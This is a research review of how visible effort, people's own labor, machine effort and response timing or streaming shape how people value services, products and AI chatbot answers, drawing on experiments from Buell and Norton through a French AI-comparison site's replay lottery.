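In *Two-sided Impacts of Identity Disclosure in e-Customer Service Platforms*, Jung found a similar change in behavior among staff who handle complaints online. Staff replied faster and more effectively when they knew customers could see who they were, and customers were more satisfied. But customers who could see the staff's ethnic backgrounds preferred staff from the majority group, so a more open service can also invite prejudice.

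A smaller experiment by Buell and colleagues kept the food the same. At another dining hall, 48 people rated a sandwich and the service one day and came back for a second sandwich the next. Staff had already made the second sandwich and put it in a cooler. Half the people went straight to the cooler, and the other half first stood in line where they could watch staff work at the sandwich station.

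Compared with the day before, the people who had watched valued the service 0.27 points more, while the others valued it 0.27 points less. Satisfaction with the sandwich fell by similar amounts in the two groups, 0.63 and 0.70 points. This suggests that people can value a service more for its visible work without thinking the product is any better. But the difference in sandwich satisfaction has a margin of error of about one point in either direction, so there could still be a fairly large effect.

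### Does the display tell people something true?

A customer who watches a travel site check dozens of airlines learns something about the site, so a higher rating might just be a sensible response. A wait can also be informative. *Replication Report for "Inferring Quality from Wait Time"* (Davis, Flicker and colleagues, 2023) describes a queuing experiment by Kremer and Debo in which only some buyers knew how good a product was. When enough buyers knew, the rest could infer the quality from the wait, much as a tourist might avoid an empty restaurant. A progress bar on a travel site doesn't show what other customers know, which may be one reason why waiting in front of it did not make the site seem better.

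Buell and Norton's first experiment does not answer the objection, because the people who saw only the progress bar never learned which sites the service had searched. The experiment in which people chose between two travel sites answers it a little better, because everyone could see that both sites returned the same flights. But people might still have trusted the site with the display to do a better job next time.

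The experiment with the list of 100 sites is a stronger test. People who saw the list and then waited thought the service had searched about 53 sites, while those who watched the display thought it had searched 28. Yet the people who saw the list valued the service less, at 4.49 compared with 5.13. If the display worked by telling people how much the service had searched, those who saw the list should have valued it more. The display also didn't seem to work by reassuring people, since those who watched it reported about as much uncertainty during the wait as those who saw only the bar.

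In the experiment with 3 or 36 sites, Buell and Norton told everyone which sites the service was searching, and the display still raised perceived value. Together, these two experiments make it unlikely that the effect comes only from learning how many sites the service searched.

Buell and Norton's experiments don't rule out every explanation based on information. Only the display showed fares arriving during the search, and people may have taken this as evidence that the site was doing what it had promised. An experimenter could remove that evidence by telling people in advance that the animation is a recording and would look the same whatever the site was doing. Labroo and Kim gave their students a similar warning about a blurry font, and the blurry advert lost its advantage. None of Buell and Norton's five experiments included such a warning.

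## Do people overvalue work they had a hand in?

In experiments on the IKEA effect, people do the work themselves and then say what the result is worth, often by bidding real money for it, whereas the travel site's customers only watched a search and the poem's readers were told how long it had taken to write.

### Boxes, origami and Lego

In their first experiment, Norton and colleagues had some of 52 students assemble a plain black IKEA storage box from its instructions and gave the others a ready-made one to inspect. Everyone then bid for their box. The researchers would draw a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much would buy the box at that price. Bids determined whether students bought the box but not what they paid, so students had no reason to bid more or less than it was worth to them. Builders bid $0.78 on average, and the others bid $0.48.

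In the second experiment, some people folded an origami crane or frog and then bid for their own work. They bid 23 cents on average, while other people bid 5 cents for the same pieces. A third group bid an average of 27 cents for origami by experienced folders, only slightly more than the makers bid for their own.

People might value a paper frog they made simply because they are fond of it, which would not be an error of judgment. So Norton and colleagues asked 14 more students to fold a crane, bid for it and guess what the average student would bid. On average, they bid 19 cents and guessed 21 cents. The group is very small, but its guesses suggest that makers expect others to value their work as much as they do.

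In the third experiment, 118 students worked in pairs, each with a different Lego set of 10 to 12 pieces. They bid on their own set and their partner's, and the higher bidder bought each set.

| What people did with their set | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received it ready-made | $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Built it, then took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

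Only people who built their set and left it whole bid reliably more for their own than for their partner's. They also tended to bid more for their partner's set than the other groups did, perhaps because building had made Lego more appealing or because they expected a tougher rival. The difference between the two bids is therefore a better measure of the IKEA effect than the 84 cents alone.

In Norton and colleagues' last experiment, 39 students assembled storage boxes, but some had to stop before the final two steps. Those who finished bid $1.46 on average for their box, and those who stopped bid $0.59, even though they had all the parts and could easily have finished it. This fits the researchers' claim that labor adds value only when it succeeds. However, nobody bid on a ready-made box, so the experiment can't show whether unfinished work added no value or just less. An unfinished box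 is also slightly worse to buy, which could explain part of the difference.

### How large is the effect?

In *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, the same team (Mochon, Norton and Ariely, 2012) found the effect again with a Lego car. People who built the car bid an average of $1.20 for it, compared with $0.57 among people who received it assembled.

A German team replicated the effect with bracelets made of small rubber bands. Barth ran the study with Sarstedt and Neubert on 103 students in five groups, and it appears in Barth's *Selected Contributions to Psychological Ownership Research in Consumer Behavior* (2019). Students who made a bracelet offered €1.36 more than students who picked a ready-made one and wrote an essay about it. The essay was a useful control because it meant both groups spent time thinking about their bracelet. The effect disappeared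 when students had to take their bracelets apart.

The broadest evidence comes from *When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023), a dissertation that combines 45 comparisons of how people valued a product. On average, people valued a product 0.57 standard deviations more when they had worked on it themselves. Pelled also found signs that weak results had gone unpublished, and a standard correction for this lowered the estimate to 0.38. If valuations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who built the item would value it more than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 66% of the time at the first estimate and 61% at the second, where 50% would mean no effect.

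A better fit with people's tastes doesn't seem to explain why they place a higher value on products they helped make. Many of these studies let people tailor the product, but the effect averaged 0.58 in those studies and 0.56 in the rest. Individual results varied much more than chance would predict, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

### Why would labor add value?

The oldest explanation is that people justify effort they have already spent. In a 1959 experiment by Aronson and Mills, women who went through a harsher initiation to join a dull discussion group liked the group more. But the people who built their Lego and then took it apart did the most work and bid about half as much as the people who only built it, so effort justification can't be the whole explanation. They had also handled the pieces for longer, which counts against the idea that touching a thing is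 enough to make it seem valuable.

Mochon and colleagues think people value what they make because it shows they are competent. They asked people how proud they were of the Lego car and whether they planned to show it off. After they adjusted for the answers, the gap in bids between builders and non-builders fell from $0.62 to $0.29 and was no longer statistically significant. This is only weak support for their explanation, since people who value a car more for some other reason might also be prouder of it.

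Mochon and colleagues' next experiment is more convincing because it changed people's need to feel competent. Before giving 119 students a storage box, they had some of them write about their most important personal value, which tends to make people feel secure about themselves. The rest wrote about a value they had ranked ninth. Among students who wrote about the ninth-ranked value, builders offered $0.72 for the box and non-builders $0.46. Among those who wrote about their most important value, builders offered $0.49 and non-builders $0.58, a gap that could easily be chance. So the IKEA effect seemed to disappear when people had less need to prove themselves, although the evidence for this only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

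Another explanation is psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine" whether or not one legally owns it. The students who made bracelets felt much more ownership, and in Barth's analysis this feeling accounted for a little over half of the extra money they offered. Across 13 studies, Pelled found that the more people's work increased their feeling of ownership, the more it increased how much they valued the product. Pelled found only four studies that measured pride and similar feelings, too few to compare this explanation fairly with ownership.

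Feeling that something is yours does not always make you overvalue it. In *MyPortfolio*, Brunner, Gamm and Mill (2022) had investors either build a financial portfolio or receive one. Building it made people more attached to it but changed neither the value they put on it nor how they traded. One possible reason is that people can work out what a portfolio is worth in money, which leaves less room for feelings. Barth reports that people who had designed a thermos mug offered less for it after other customers criticized the design, but felt just as strongly that it was theirs. The drop in price was significant only by a looser standard than usual.

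People may also treat their own effort as evidence of quality, as they do with other people's. In *Work More, Then Feel More*, Jiga-Boy, Toma and Corneille surveyed 139 PhD students who had submitted a paper to a journal. Students who thought they had put more effort into their paper also rated it higher, by about 0.2 points for each extra point of effort on seven-point scales. Nobody else rated the papers, so the students may have been right. One of the three questions about quality was about how complex the paper was, and complex papers probably take more work.

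The advertising-slogan experiment from the same paper tested whether such judgments are accurate. Some of its 35 students had to take their time, think of as many slogans for an energy drink as possible and choose one. The rest had to use the first slogan that came to mind. The first group rated their own slogans at 4.84 out of 7, and the second group rated theirs at 3.95. But 24 outside judges rated the two sets almost the same, at 2.54 and 2.48.

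The students who took their time had a decent reason to be confident, since they had picked their favorite of several slogans, but they were mistaken about how much this had helped. Even the students who rushed rated their slogans about 1.5 points higher than the judges did. Some of that gap may be because the judges saw all 35 slogans, while each student saw only their own.

None of these explanations fully rules out the others. The evidence is least favorable to the idea that effort adds value regardless of how the work turns out. Competence and ownership are harder to separate because finishing something tends to increase both.

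### Work made together with AI

At least two experiments have found the IKEA effect in work that people made with AI. *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI* (Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann, 2024) tested 174 people in Germany who created images with an AI system. They valued the images more when they had put more effort into making them.

In a randomized trial, Nemeth and Czuprak (2025), *The IKEA effect in human-AI collaboration*, had people produce a text with ChatGPT. Those who had helped to make their text preferred it and would pay more for it. They were also more satisfied with ChatGPT and would pay more for the application. The second result matters more for ratings of AI systems, because it suggests that people who value their own work more may give the tool some of the credit. But the texts also suited their makers' preferences better, so part of the higher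 rating may have been deserved.

The effect of having a hand in the work seems less reliable for text than for boxes or Lego. In three experiments without AI, Pelled had some people put a jumbled health message back in order while others just read it. In the first two, people who had done the work put a higher price on the editing but did not think the text was any better. In the third, with 534 people, those who solved a difficult version rated the text at 6.04 on average, compared with 5.79 for those who only read it, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Someone who spent an hour correcting a chatbot's essay could similarly feel that the work was valuable without thinking much of the essay.

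The closest evidence for software is a 2017 study by Fink and Geldman, which Pelled cites as having found the effect in people who built a mobile app. The study predates AI coding assistants. No published experiment seems to test whether people overvalue code they wrote with AI, or the work of an AI agent they have steered.

### When the AI does most of the work

If people's labor creates the extra value, that value should shrink when an AI system takes over the labor. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) tested part of this idea, that people feel less ownership when they do less of the work. They had 31 people produce four short stories each, one by writing it themselves and three by writing prompts of different lengths for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model.

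| What people wrote | Psychological ownership (1–7) | Effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of at least 3 words | 1.80 | 1.39 |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | 3.39 |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 3.94 |
| The whole story, 150–200 words | 6.29 | 4.35 |

Ownership rose with effort, but effort doesn't fully explain it. Writing the longest prompts took about as many words as writing a story, and people did not reliably find it easier. They still felt much less ownership of the result, so whose words end up on the page also seems to matter. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites similar findings from other writing tools. Writers felt less ownership when an AI suggested whole paragraphs than when it suggested sentences, and more when they had to work the suggestions into the text by hand.

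Joshi and Vogel did not ask what the stories were worth, so their results can't show that a three-word prompt removes the IKEA effect. The effect may be weaker when people do little of the work. In Pelled's analysis, it averaged 0.34 standard deviations in studies of 3D printing, where making a product can involve little more than pressing a button, and 0.61 in the other studies. But there were only seven 3D printing studies, so the difference could be chance. Norton and colleagues also suspected that joint projects would weaken the effect by spreading ownership over several people, and an AI system that does most of a task might do the same.

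The effect could shrink as agents need less help, because someone who types one line and comes back to a finished program has built very little. An interface could also strengthen the effect by giving users more work. Joshi and Vogel tested a submit button that users had to hold down longer if their prompt was short, with delays of up to 20 or 60 seconds, and people wrote longer prompts. If writing longer prompts makes users value the output more, such a button might raise a product's ratings, though the longer prompts could also improve the output itself.

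### Users and outside raters

A user who has spent an hour prompting and correcting a system is much like someone who has built a box. A paid rater who reads the finished output is more like an outsider bidding on origami that someone else folded. Leaving aside any discount for work labelled as AI-made, we should expect the user to rate a successful result higher than the rater does.

An agent's visible effort can sway both the user who worked with it and an outside rater, but only the user has their own labor to value too. The user also knows what the task was for and which mistakes the agent has already corrected, so overvaluation doesn't explain the whole gap between their ratings.

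How much a user's own labor distorts the results also depends on what the user is comparing. Suppose a user's rating of an answer is its quality plus a bonus *m* for the work the user put in. In a blind vote, the user writes one prompt and two models answer it, so the bonus is probably about the same for both and cancels out:

(quality of A + *m*) − (quality of B + *m*) = quality of A − quality of B

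The formula that turns votes into scores uses only this difference, so the IKEA effect should do little harm there. It could do more harm when users give a single score to a long session, because that score includes the whole bonus. It could also favor a familiar assistant if users compare what they produced with it over an hour to a new assistant's first attempt.

The bonus should also depend on whether the work succeeds. If an agent gives up after an hour of corrections, the experiments with unfinished boxes suggest the user's effort will add little to how much they value the work. Even when the agent succeeds, needing twenty corrections is good evidence that it isn't very capable, so the user might overrate the finished program and still give the agent a low score.

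## Does effort count in a machine's favour?

The older experiments were about human poets, painters and blacksmiths. The effort heuristic can inflate ratings of an AI system only if people believe that a machine can make an effort and give it credit for doing so. Experiments show that people attribute effort to machines, though less than to humans. Whether they give credit for it seems to depend on the task and the kind of machine, and the credit has been small where researchers have measured it well.

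### Slow algorithms lose trust

The main evidence that machine effort doesn't count comes from Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. They ran seven studies with 1,928 people. In the first, 304 people imagined being university admissions officers who had to predict how well applicants would do. Some consulted a colleague and others a statistical algorithm called StatCast. For each of six applicants, they read that the prediction had come quickly ("immediately", for example) or slowly ("after a long pause"), and rated how accurate they thought it was.

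People thought the colleague's predictions were more accurate when they were slow, but thought those of StatCast, the algorithm, were more accurate when they were quick. A second study of 302 people found the same pattern with sales forecasts. The penalty for a slow algorithm was small, with effect sizes of 0.11 and 0.14, both below the 0.2 that counts as a small effect.

To find out why, Efendić and colleagues asked another 486 people how much effort had gone into each sales forecast. People thought both the colleague and StatCast had worked harder when they took longer. But on average they rated the colleague's slow forecasts 4.85 out of 7 for accuracy and the quick ones 3.34, while they rated StatCast's slow forecasts 4.69 and its quick ones 4.91. The more effort people thought the colleague had made, the more accurate they thought the forecast was, but perceived effort and perceived accuracy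 were unrelated for StatCast.

The researchers' explanation is that people think forecasting is hard for humans but easy for algorithms. When asked about predicting sales, 81% of the people who answered about humans said it was difficult, and 79% of those who answered about algorithms said it was easy. Kupor and colleagues had earlier found that people admire careful thought about hard decisions but not particularly about easy ones. People therefore see a colleague who takes a long time over a forecast as doing what the task requires. A slow algorithm is working harder too, but because the calculation seems easy, people see no reason why its answer should be any better.

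This explains why slowness doesn't help an algorithm, but not why it hurts. If people ignored StatCast's effort, they should have judged its slow forecasts as favourably as its quick ones. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people might take slowness as a sign that the program has a bug, but they did not test this.

The penalty also appeared with real predictions. In one study, 236 people rated 12 football predictions from the statistics website FiveThirtyEight, which were described to each person as either all quick or all slow. The slow predictions averaged 4.06 and the quick ones 4.68. The gap was 0.44 points on the first prediction and 0.78 on the last, so people did not get used to a slow algorithm. In another study, people were more inclined to drop a StatCast forecast and ask a colleague when the forecast was slow. A smaller group that knew nothing about StatCast's speed answered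 much like people who had a quick forecast, which suggests that slowness reduces trust rather than speed increasing it.

In the last study, 200 people saw StatCast's response time in seconds for each of 12 football predictions, roughly 1 to 3 for quick ones and 11 to 13 for slow ones. They then picked three predictions and earned five pence for each one that came true. Quick predictions made up 63.5% of the picks. Chance decided which predictions were quick, so the share would have been about half if people didn't care about speed. The share was 59.3% for British participants and 67.6% for Americans, who knew less about the league. This fits the idea that people rely more on a cue when they can't judge the work itself.

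There are exceptions. When Efendić and colleagues described the forecaster as having average expertise in a supplementary study, people thought slow predictions were more accurate whether they came from a human or an algorithm. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) report the opposite of the main finding in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. They argue that a fast response may be the wrong goal when an algorithm helps with a decision as serious as parole.

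### Machines that seem to try harder

Shoppers sometimes give a program credit for effort. In *Scratch My Back and I'll Scratch Yours*, Tsekouras, Li and Benbasat (2018) studied recommendation agents, programs that suggest products based on a customer's preferences. In two experiments, users thought an agent was better when they believed it had put more effort into its recommendations. They thought it was worse when they had to put in more effort themselves, but this mattered less if the agent also seemed to have worked hard.

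Tsekouras and his coauthors explain this as reciprocity, in which users seem to compare their own effort with the agent's. Their explanation resembles the gratitude explanation of the labor illusion. In the journal version, Tsekouras, Li and Benbasat (2021) report that this comparison matters less to people who already know the kind of product. The findings also show that users' own labor can lower their opinion of the tool, even though the IKEA effect may lead them to value what they made with it more.

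Two earlier conference papers support this. Li and Tsekouras (2012), in *Reciprocity in effort to personalize*, found that users' own effort lowered their opinion of the agent only when they thought they had done more than the agent had. Tsekouras and Li (2015), in *The Dual Role of Perceived Effort in Personalized Recommendations*, again found that perceived agent effort raised perceived quality. But these papers come from one small group of researchers, so they are weaker evidence than independent replications. They also concern perceived effort, which may itself depend partly on quality, because someone who gets a good recommendation may assume that the agent searched hard for it.

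Evidence about creative work is weaker. For *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024) surveyed 70 people in Bangladesh, 50 of them students, about what makes effort visible in art, music and writing. The most common choice was a video of the work being made, followed by the time spent on it and written explanations. The researchers conclude that effort cues moderately improved people's opinion of AI-made work.

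They give no figures for that improvement, however, and their questionnaire has no item that compares AI work with and without effort cues. The closest item is an open question about whether AI creators should show more of their process. In the survey's best-known result, 72.9% said they would pay more for human-made work, but Sultana and colleagues had asked them to choose between a human work with visible effort and an AI work with no visible process. The result therefore doesn't show whether people would pay more for the human, the effort or both. The answers are also hypothetical, since no one spent any money.

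In *Will people embrace AI art?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test. They told 60 students that an AI model named SuperPainter takes 30 to 40 minutes over each picture and calls on several other models and tools. The students then rated 78 paintings labelled as the work of human artists, ordinary AI or SuperPainter. In fact, AI tools had made all of them, and other people who saw the paintings without labels had rated the three sets about equally.

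The students thought humans put in the most effort, followed by SuperPainter and then ordinary AI. They also rated SuperPainter's paintings as more creative, beautiful and refined than ordinary AI's, though they did not reliably like them more. Paintings labelled as human-made were rated highest on every measure.

SuperPainter is closer to a modern AI agent than StatCast is, because it uses tools and works slowly. But Zhang and colleagues also told the students that a company had spent four years and 500 million yuan developing it. A student could reasonably expect better pictures from such an expensive model, even if it made them in a second. The students may have given the higher ratings to credit the machine's effort, or just because they believed SuperPainter was a better painter.

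### Why people value AI-made work less

Most research on effort and AI examines why people value work less when they think a machine made it, not whether effort counts in the machine's favour. In *The Algorithm Discount*, Rix, Berger and colleagues (2025) studied this with digital news, interviewing 41 people and running a choice-based conjoint analysis with 421. In this method, people repeatedly choose between products that differ in several features, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. The features included the article's source and its price on an imagined pay-per-article site, according to *Jennifer Rix*, Sawtooth Software's profile of the lead author. Including a price lets researchers express the discount in money. For example, if readers were equally likely to choose a human-written article at 50 cents and a similar AI-written one at 40, the discount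 would be 10 cents.

Rix and colleagues found that the discount depends on how much love and effort people believe went into the article, how curious they are about algorithm-made products, and the type of article. Heimstad, Wien and Gaustad (2025), in *Machine heuristic in algorithm aversion*, also attribute part of the gap between AI-made and human-made work to people seeing less effort and creativity in what AI produces.

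The clearest experiments give people identical works with different labels. In *Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers* (Magni, Park and Chao, 2023), 303 Americans rated the creativity of five supermarket posters, and 802 others rated five ideas for new businesses. Half of each group believed that AI had made the works, and half believed that a person had. They rated the AI's effort much lower than the person's, with averages of 4.11 against 5.32 for the posters and 3.38 against 4.56 for the business ideas. Yet creativity ratings under the two labels differed by only 0.03 points for the posters and 0.02 for the business ideas.

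Magni and colleagues still conclude that low perceived effort lowers the creativity ratings of AI work, because people who perceived more effort gave higher ratings. For the posters, each extra point of perceived effort went with 0.25 points of creativity. The effort gap should then have cost the AI about

(5.32 − 4.11) × 0.25 = 0.30 points

The actual gap was a tenth of that. So if effort lowered the AI's ratings, something else about the AI label must have raised them by nearly as much. Some people may have been impressed that a machine could design a poster at all. Or effort may have had less influence than calculated. People rated the posters before they rated the effort, so those who found the posters creative may have concluded that they took a lot of work.

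The label seems to matter more for art. In a study by Magni and colleagues, 131 students in Hong Kong rated the creativity of Australian Aboriginal paintings at 3.43 out of 5 when they thought AI had made them and 3.65 when they thought a human had. Zhang and colleagues also found a clear preference for paintings labelled as human-made, but no reliable difference when 102 students rated the novelty and usefulness of possible uses for scientific materials.

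Low effort is only one possible reason people mark down AI art. In their other experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that students chose AI-labelled paintings less often after reading that a company might replace its artists with AI. Students also reported paying less attention to a painting's emotions when it was labelled as AI-made.

An AI label can also affect the rater's own effort. In *When AI Does the Work* (Milanova and Wang, 2026), people in the United States and the Netherlands evaluated identical slogans for public health campaigns. The AI label changed how meaningful they found the task and how much effort they were willing to contribute. If raters check AI work less carefully, they may rely more on effort cues when they judge it.

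### Missing human effort and added machine effort

A low rating for AI work doesn't show that people would reward a machine for working harder. They may regret the absence of a human's labor, which no amount of computing can replace. A simple equation keeps the two apart:

rating = quality + *h* × human effort + *m* × machine effort + other effects of the label

Comparing a human label with an AI label mostly reveals *h* and the label's other effects. To learn about *m*, researchers have to compare two AI-made works that differ only in how hard the machine seems to have worked.

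In one experiment, Magni and colleagues showed 808 people five of the Aboriginal paintings and varied both the stated maker and how long the painting had supposedly taken. The table shows how far each combination's rating fell below the highest one on a five-point creativity scale.

| Stated maker and effort | Creativity compared with the top combination |
|---|---|
| Human, high effort | 0 |
| Human, low effort | −0.11 |
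| AI, high effort | −0.44 |
| AI, low effort | −0.54 |

Paintings that supposedly took more effort scored higher, by about the same amount for an AI (0.10 points) as for a human (0.11). But a painting that supposedly took a human little effort still scored 0.33 points higher than one that supposedly took an AI a lot. The AI's extra effort made up for less than a quarter of the difference between its score and the human's.

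This is the best evidence that machine effort can inflate a rating, since the paintings were the same and nobody described one AI as more expensive than another. It also suggests that the earlier correlations overstated the effect of effort. The longer times raised perceived effort by 0.66 points and creativity ratings by 0.10. That is about 0.15 points of creativity for each point of effort, compared with 0.25 for the posters. The comparison is rough because the works and the effort questions differed.

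For ratings of AI systems, *m* matters more than the size of the discount. When a rater compares two AI answers, the discount should be about the same for both and cancel out, because neither has a human maker. Any difference in how hard the two systems seem to have worked does not cancel out.

### When would machine effort earn credit?

Taking longer helped an AI painter but hurt StatCast's forecasts, possibly because people think painting is harder for a machine. Efendić and colleagues tested the role of difficulty in two studies with 100 people each. They described a prediction as easy when nine or ten pieces of information were available and as very difficult when there were only one or two. In both studies, people thought slow answers were more accurate than quick ones for difficult predictions. For easy predictions, people thought slow answers were less accurate in one study, and there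 was no reliable difference in the other.

These results combine humans and algorithms, and slowness still helped humans more than algorithms in both studies, so difficulty is probably only part of the explanation. The test was also slightly odd for a machine, because predicting from only two facts about a student is hard, but it is not obvious what an algorithm would do with more time.

The kind of system may matter for that reason. Efendić and colleagues suspect that people see algorithms as tools that follow fixed procedures. A formula gives the same answer however long it takes, so a delay can only mean that something is slowing it down. An AI agent, however, can use extra time to search more sources or test its work. People who know this have reason to expect a better result from a slower run, as they might from SuperPainter.

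People in the StatCast studies also learned how long the algorithm took but not what it was doing. Customers of Buell and Norton's travel site valued it less when they saw only a progress bar while they waited, and more when they could see the search. The two sets of results are compatible because an unexplained delay may lower trust in a machine even if a visible search of the same length would raise it.

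Expectations have probably changed too. Efendić and colleagues published their studies almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, note that chatbot providers now offer "fast" and "thinking" modes side by side, and that developers build reasoning models to use more computation before they reply. People who choose the slower mode presumably expect a better answer. In a recent experiment that Chen and her coauthors cite, people rated a chatbot's answers as less thoughtful when the answers began after 2 seconds than when they began after 9 or 20.

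But familiarity with AI could reduce the credit a machine gets for effort. As people watch AI systems finish harder tasks in seconds, they may come to see those tasks as easy for a machine, which is how most people already saw sales forecasting in 2020. A system that takes ten minutes to write a report would then seem slow instead of careful.

Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the football study with the same predictions and delays. Some participants would read that StatCast is a fixed formula, and others that it is a reasoning model that checks injuries and recent results before answering. All participants would also say how hard they think the task is for that system. If slowness helped only the reasoning model, the kind of system would matter. If it now helped the formula too, expectations of machines in general would have changed since 2020. No published study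 seems to have made this comparison.

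## Does the way an AI answer arrives change how it is judged?

People usually wait for a chatbot's answer in two stages. At first nothing appears, and then the text is streamed, which means it appears as the model writes it rather than all at once when the answer is complete. Engineers call the length of the first stage the time to first token. A token is the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step.

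The pause before an answer and the gradual appearance of its text could each act as an effort cue, since a pause can look like thinking and unfolding text can look like work in progress. Researchers have found small effects from the length of the pause and the speed of the text. Showing the whole answer at once has a much larger effect, at least on a French website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better.

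### A pause before the first word

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues had 240 American users of AI assistants do three short tasks with the help of GPT-4o. About half created something, such as a slogan for school software. The rest gave advice, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to leave marketing to become an artist. Answers began 2, 9 or 20 seconds after each request, depending on the group, then streamed at 25 tokens a second in every group. While people waited, they saw only a pulsing cursor.

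People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. The 2-second group also rated the answers less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 versus 6.44). Both differences between these two groups are about 0.3 standard deviations. The delay did not reliably affect how much people trusted the answers, how clear or relevant they found them, or whether the answers met their expectations. People wrote about as many prompts and copied text about as often regardless of the wait.

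Tan and colleagues asked seven questions about the answers, which made it more likely that at least one difference would appear by chance. After the usual correction for this, the thoughtfulness result is right at the threshold of statistical significance and the usefulness result is not significant. A pause of several seconds probably makes a chatbot seem more thoughtful, but the evidence that it makes the answers seem more useful is weak.

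The thoughtfulness result fits what people said about the delay. Of the 140 who noticed one, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while 63 said it made little or no difference. Others suspected a fault, especially after the longest waits, and one person in the 20-second group wondered whether their internet had cut off. Tan and colleagues also cite a study in which users of AI image generators often believed the AI was thinking harder when a picture took longer.

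The three groups in the experiment read different texts because GPT-4o wrote every answer live, in reply to whatever each person typed. Some news reports overstated how well the experiment controlled the answers. WSN (2026), New York University's student newspaper, wrote that ratings rose "despite identical output across conditions", and Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* also described the content as identical. The confusion may come from NYU Tandon's press release, *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, which quotes Tan as saying that a pause can make "the same response" feel more thoughtful.

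People were assigned to groups at random, so the answers should have been about equally good on average in each group. But a long wait may have led some people to write better prompts. One person in the 20-second group put as much information as possible into each prompt to avoid having to write another. Twelve people described adapting to the delay like this, and seven of them were in that group. If their fuller prompts got better answers, they had good reason to give higher ratings.

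Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people whose answers had typically begun more than 20% later than planned. That cutoff was an extra 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group but 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so it may have removed more people from the fast group, which would make the groups less comparable.

### The speed of the text

Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, asked 297 people to imagine writing ten pieces, such as part of a story or a business email, and to click a button for an AI continuation of each. Everyone got the same ten continuations, but each one appeared in a display style picked at random from five. People then rated the quality of the text and how comfortable it was to read, on scales from −2 to 2.

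| How the text appeared | Quality | Reading comfort |
|---|---|---|
| In order, 160 words a minute | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| In order, 600 words a minute | 0.96 | 1.09 |
| In order, 6,000 words a minute | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Backwards, 600 words a minute | 0.67 | −0.10 |
| In random order, 600 words a minute | 0.61 | −0.31 |

Zhou and colleagues had expected display style to make no difference to quality ratings, and it made only a small one. It explained about 2% of the variation, and much of that came from the backwards and random styles, which no ordinary chatbot uses. The speed rated highest was 600 words a minute, slightly faster than most people read, but it scored only about 0.17 standard deviations above 6,000 words a minute.

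These results suggest that people were responding more to ease of reading than to effort. If people gave the AI credit for taking its time, the slowest text should have done best, but it did slightly worse than the text at 600 words a minute. People also thought text that appeared backwards was worse than text that appeared in order at the same speed, even though both took equally long. The five styles ranked in the same order on average quality as on average comfort.

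Some participants did think about effort. One said the slow text gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power" and so seemed more accurate. Another thought the backwards and random text looked like an error, which could have lowered its ratings for a reason other than discomfort.

### The replay lottery

compar:IA is a public website from the French Ministry of Culture that collects blind votes, much like Arena. The two answers appear side by side, and visitors can also call them equal. The site's designers expected that faster answers might seem more fluent or reliable.

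In March 2026, the site began storing answers to save money. When a visitor opened a conversation with a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site chose at random between requesting a fresh answer, which streamed as usual, and replaying a stored answer from the same model to the same prompt. It chose separately for each of the two answers on the screen. The site kept up to five answers for each pairing of model and prompt, and dropped them after 48 hours without use.

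The developers wanted replays to look like ordinary streaming, so their code released the stored text in pieces with short pauses. But a server fault cut a pause short whenever the other answer produced more text. A typical replay therefore took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer to the same set of prompts. The replay appeared almost at once, usually while the other answer was still appearing. The site showed neither answer until both models had begun, so the replay did not get a head start.

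Chen and colleagues realized that this was in effect an experiment on the site's visitors. In the public logs, they found 11,699 opening answers for which the site could have drawn either a replay or a fresh answer, and 65% were replays.

The experiment depends on the draw being random, so the researchers checked it in several ways. The site's public code describes the lottery. Of the replays, 93% match an earlier fresh answer word for word, and the rest probably came from conversations that the site has not released. For any given model and prompt, the draw was unrelated to the time of day, the visitor's experience with the site or the side of the screen. Replayed answers were about 1.3% longer than fresh ones. Longer answers tend to win more votes, so any effect of this difference should have slightly favored the replays.

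The comparison has to be between answers to the same prompt because the share of replays varied by prompt and model. Chen and colleagues also held the week constant because that share jumped from 42% to 74% in early April.

### What happened to the votes

Visitors cast 1,005 decisive votes, meaning votes for one answer instead of a tie, in conversations where at least one answer was in the lottery. Without its adjustments for prompt, week and pair of models, the main calculation looks like this:

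chance that the left answer wins = baseline + *β* × (*L* − *R*)

*L* is 1 if the left answer is a replay and 0 if it is fresh, and *R* is the same for the right answer. Chen and colleagues estimated *β* at −25.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±9 points. An answer that would win half its decisive votes when it streams would win only about 24% as a replay. Converted to a score, that is a drop of about 1.1, nearly three times the 0.4 gap that a 60–40 split produces.

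The lottery compares different answers to the same prompt, but the stored texts also make it possible to compare identical wording. Visitors cast decisive votes on 265 texts both when they streamed and when they appeared at once. On average, the same text won 57% of these votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. This comparison is not fully random, since a text had to appear fresh before the site could replay it. But differences in wording don't explain the penalty, and the two methods give similar results.

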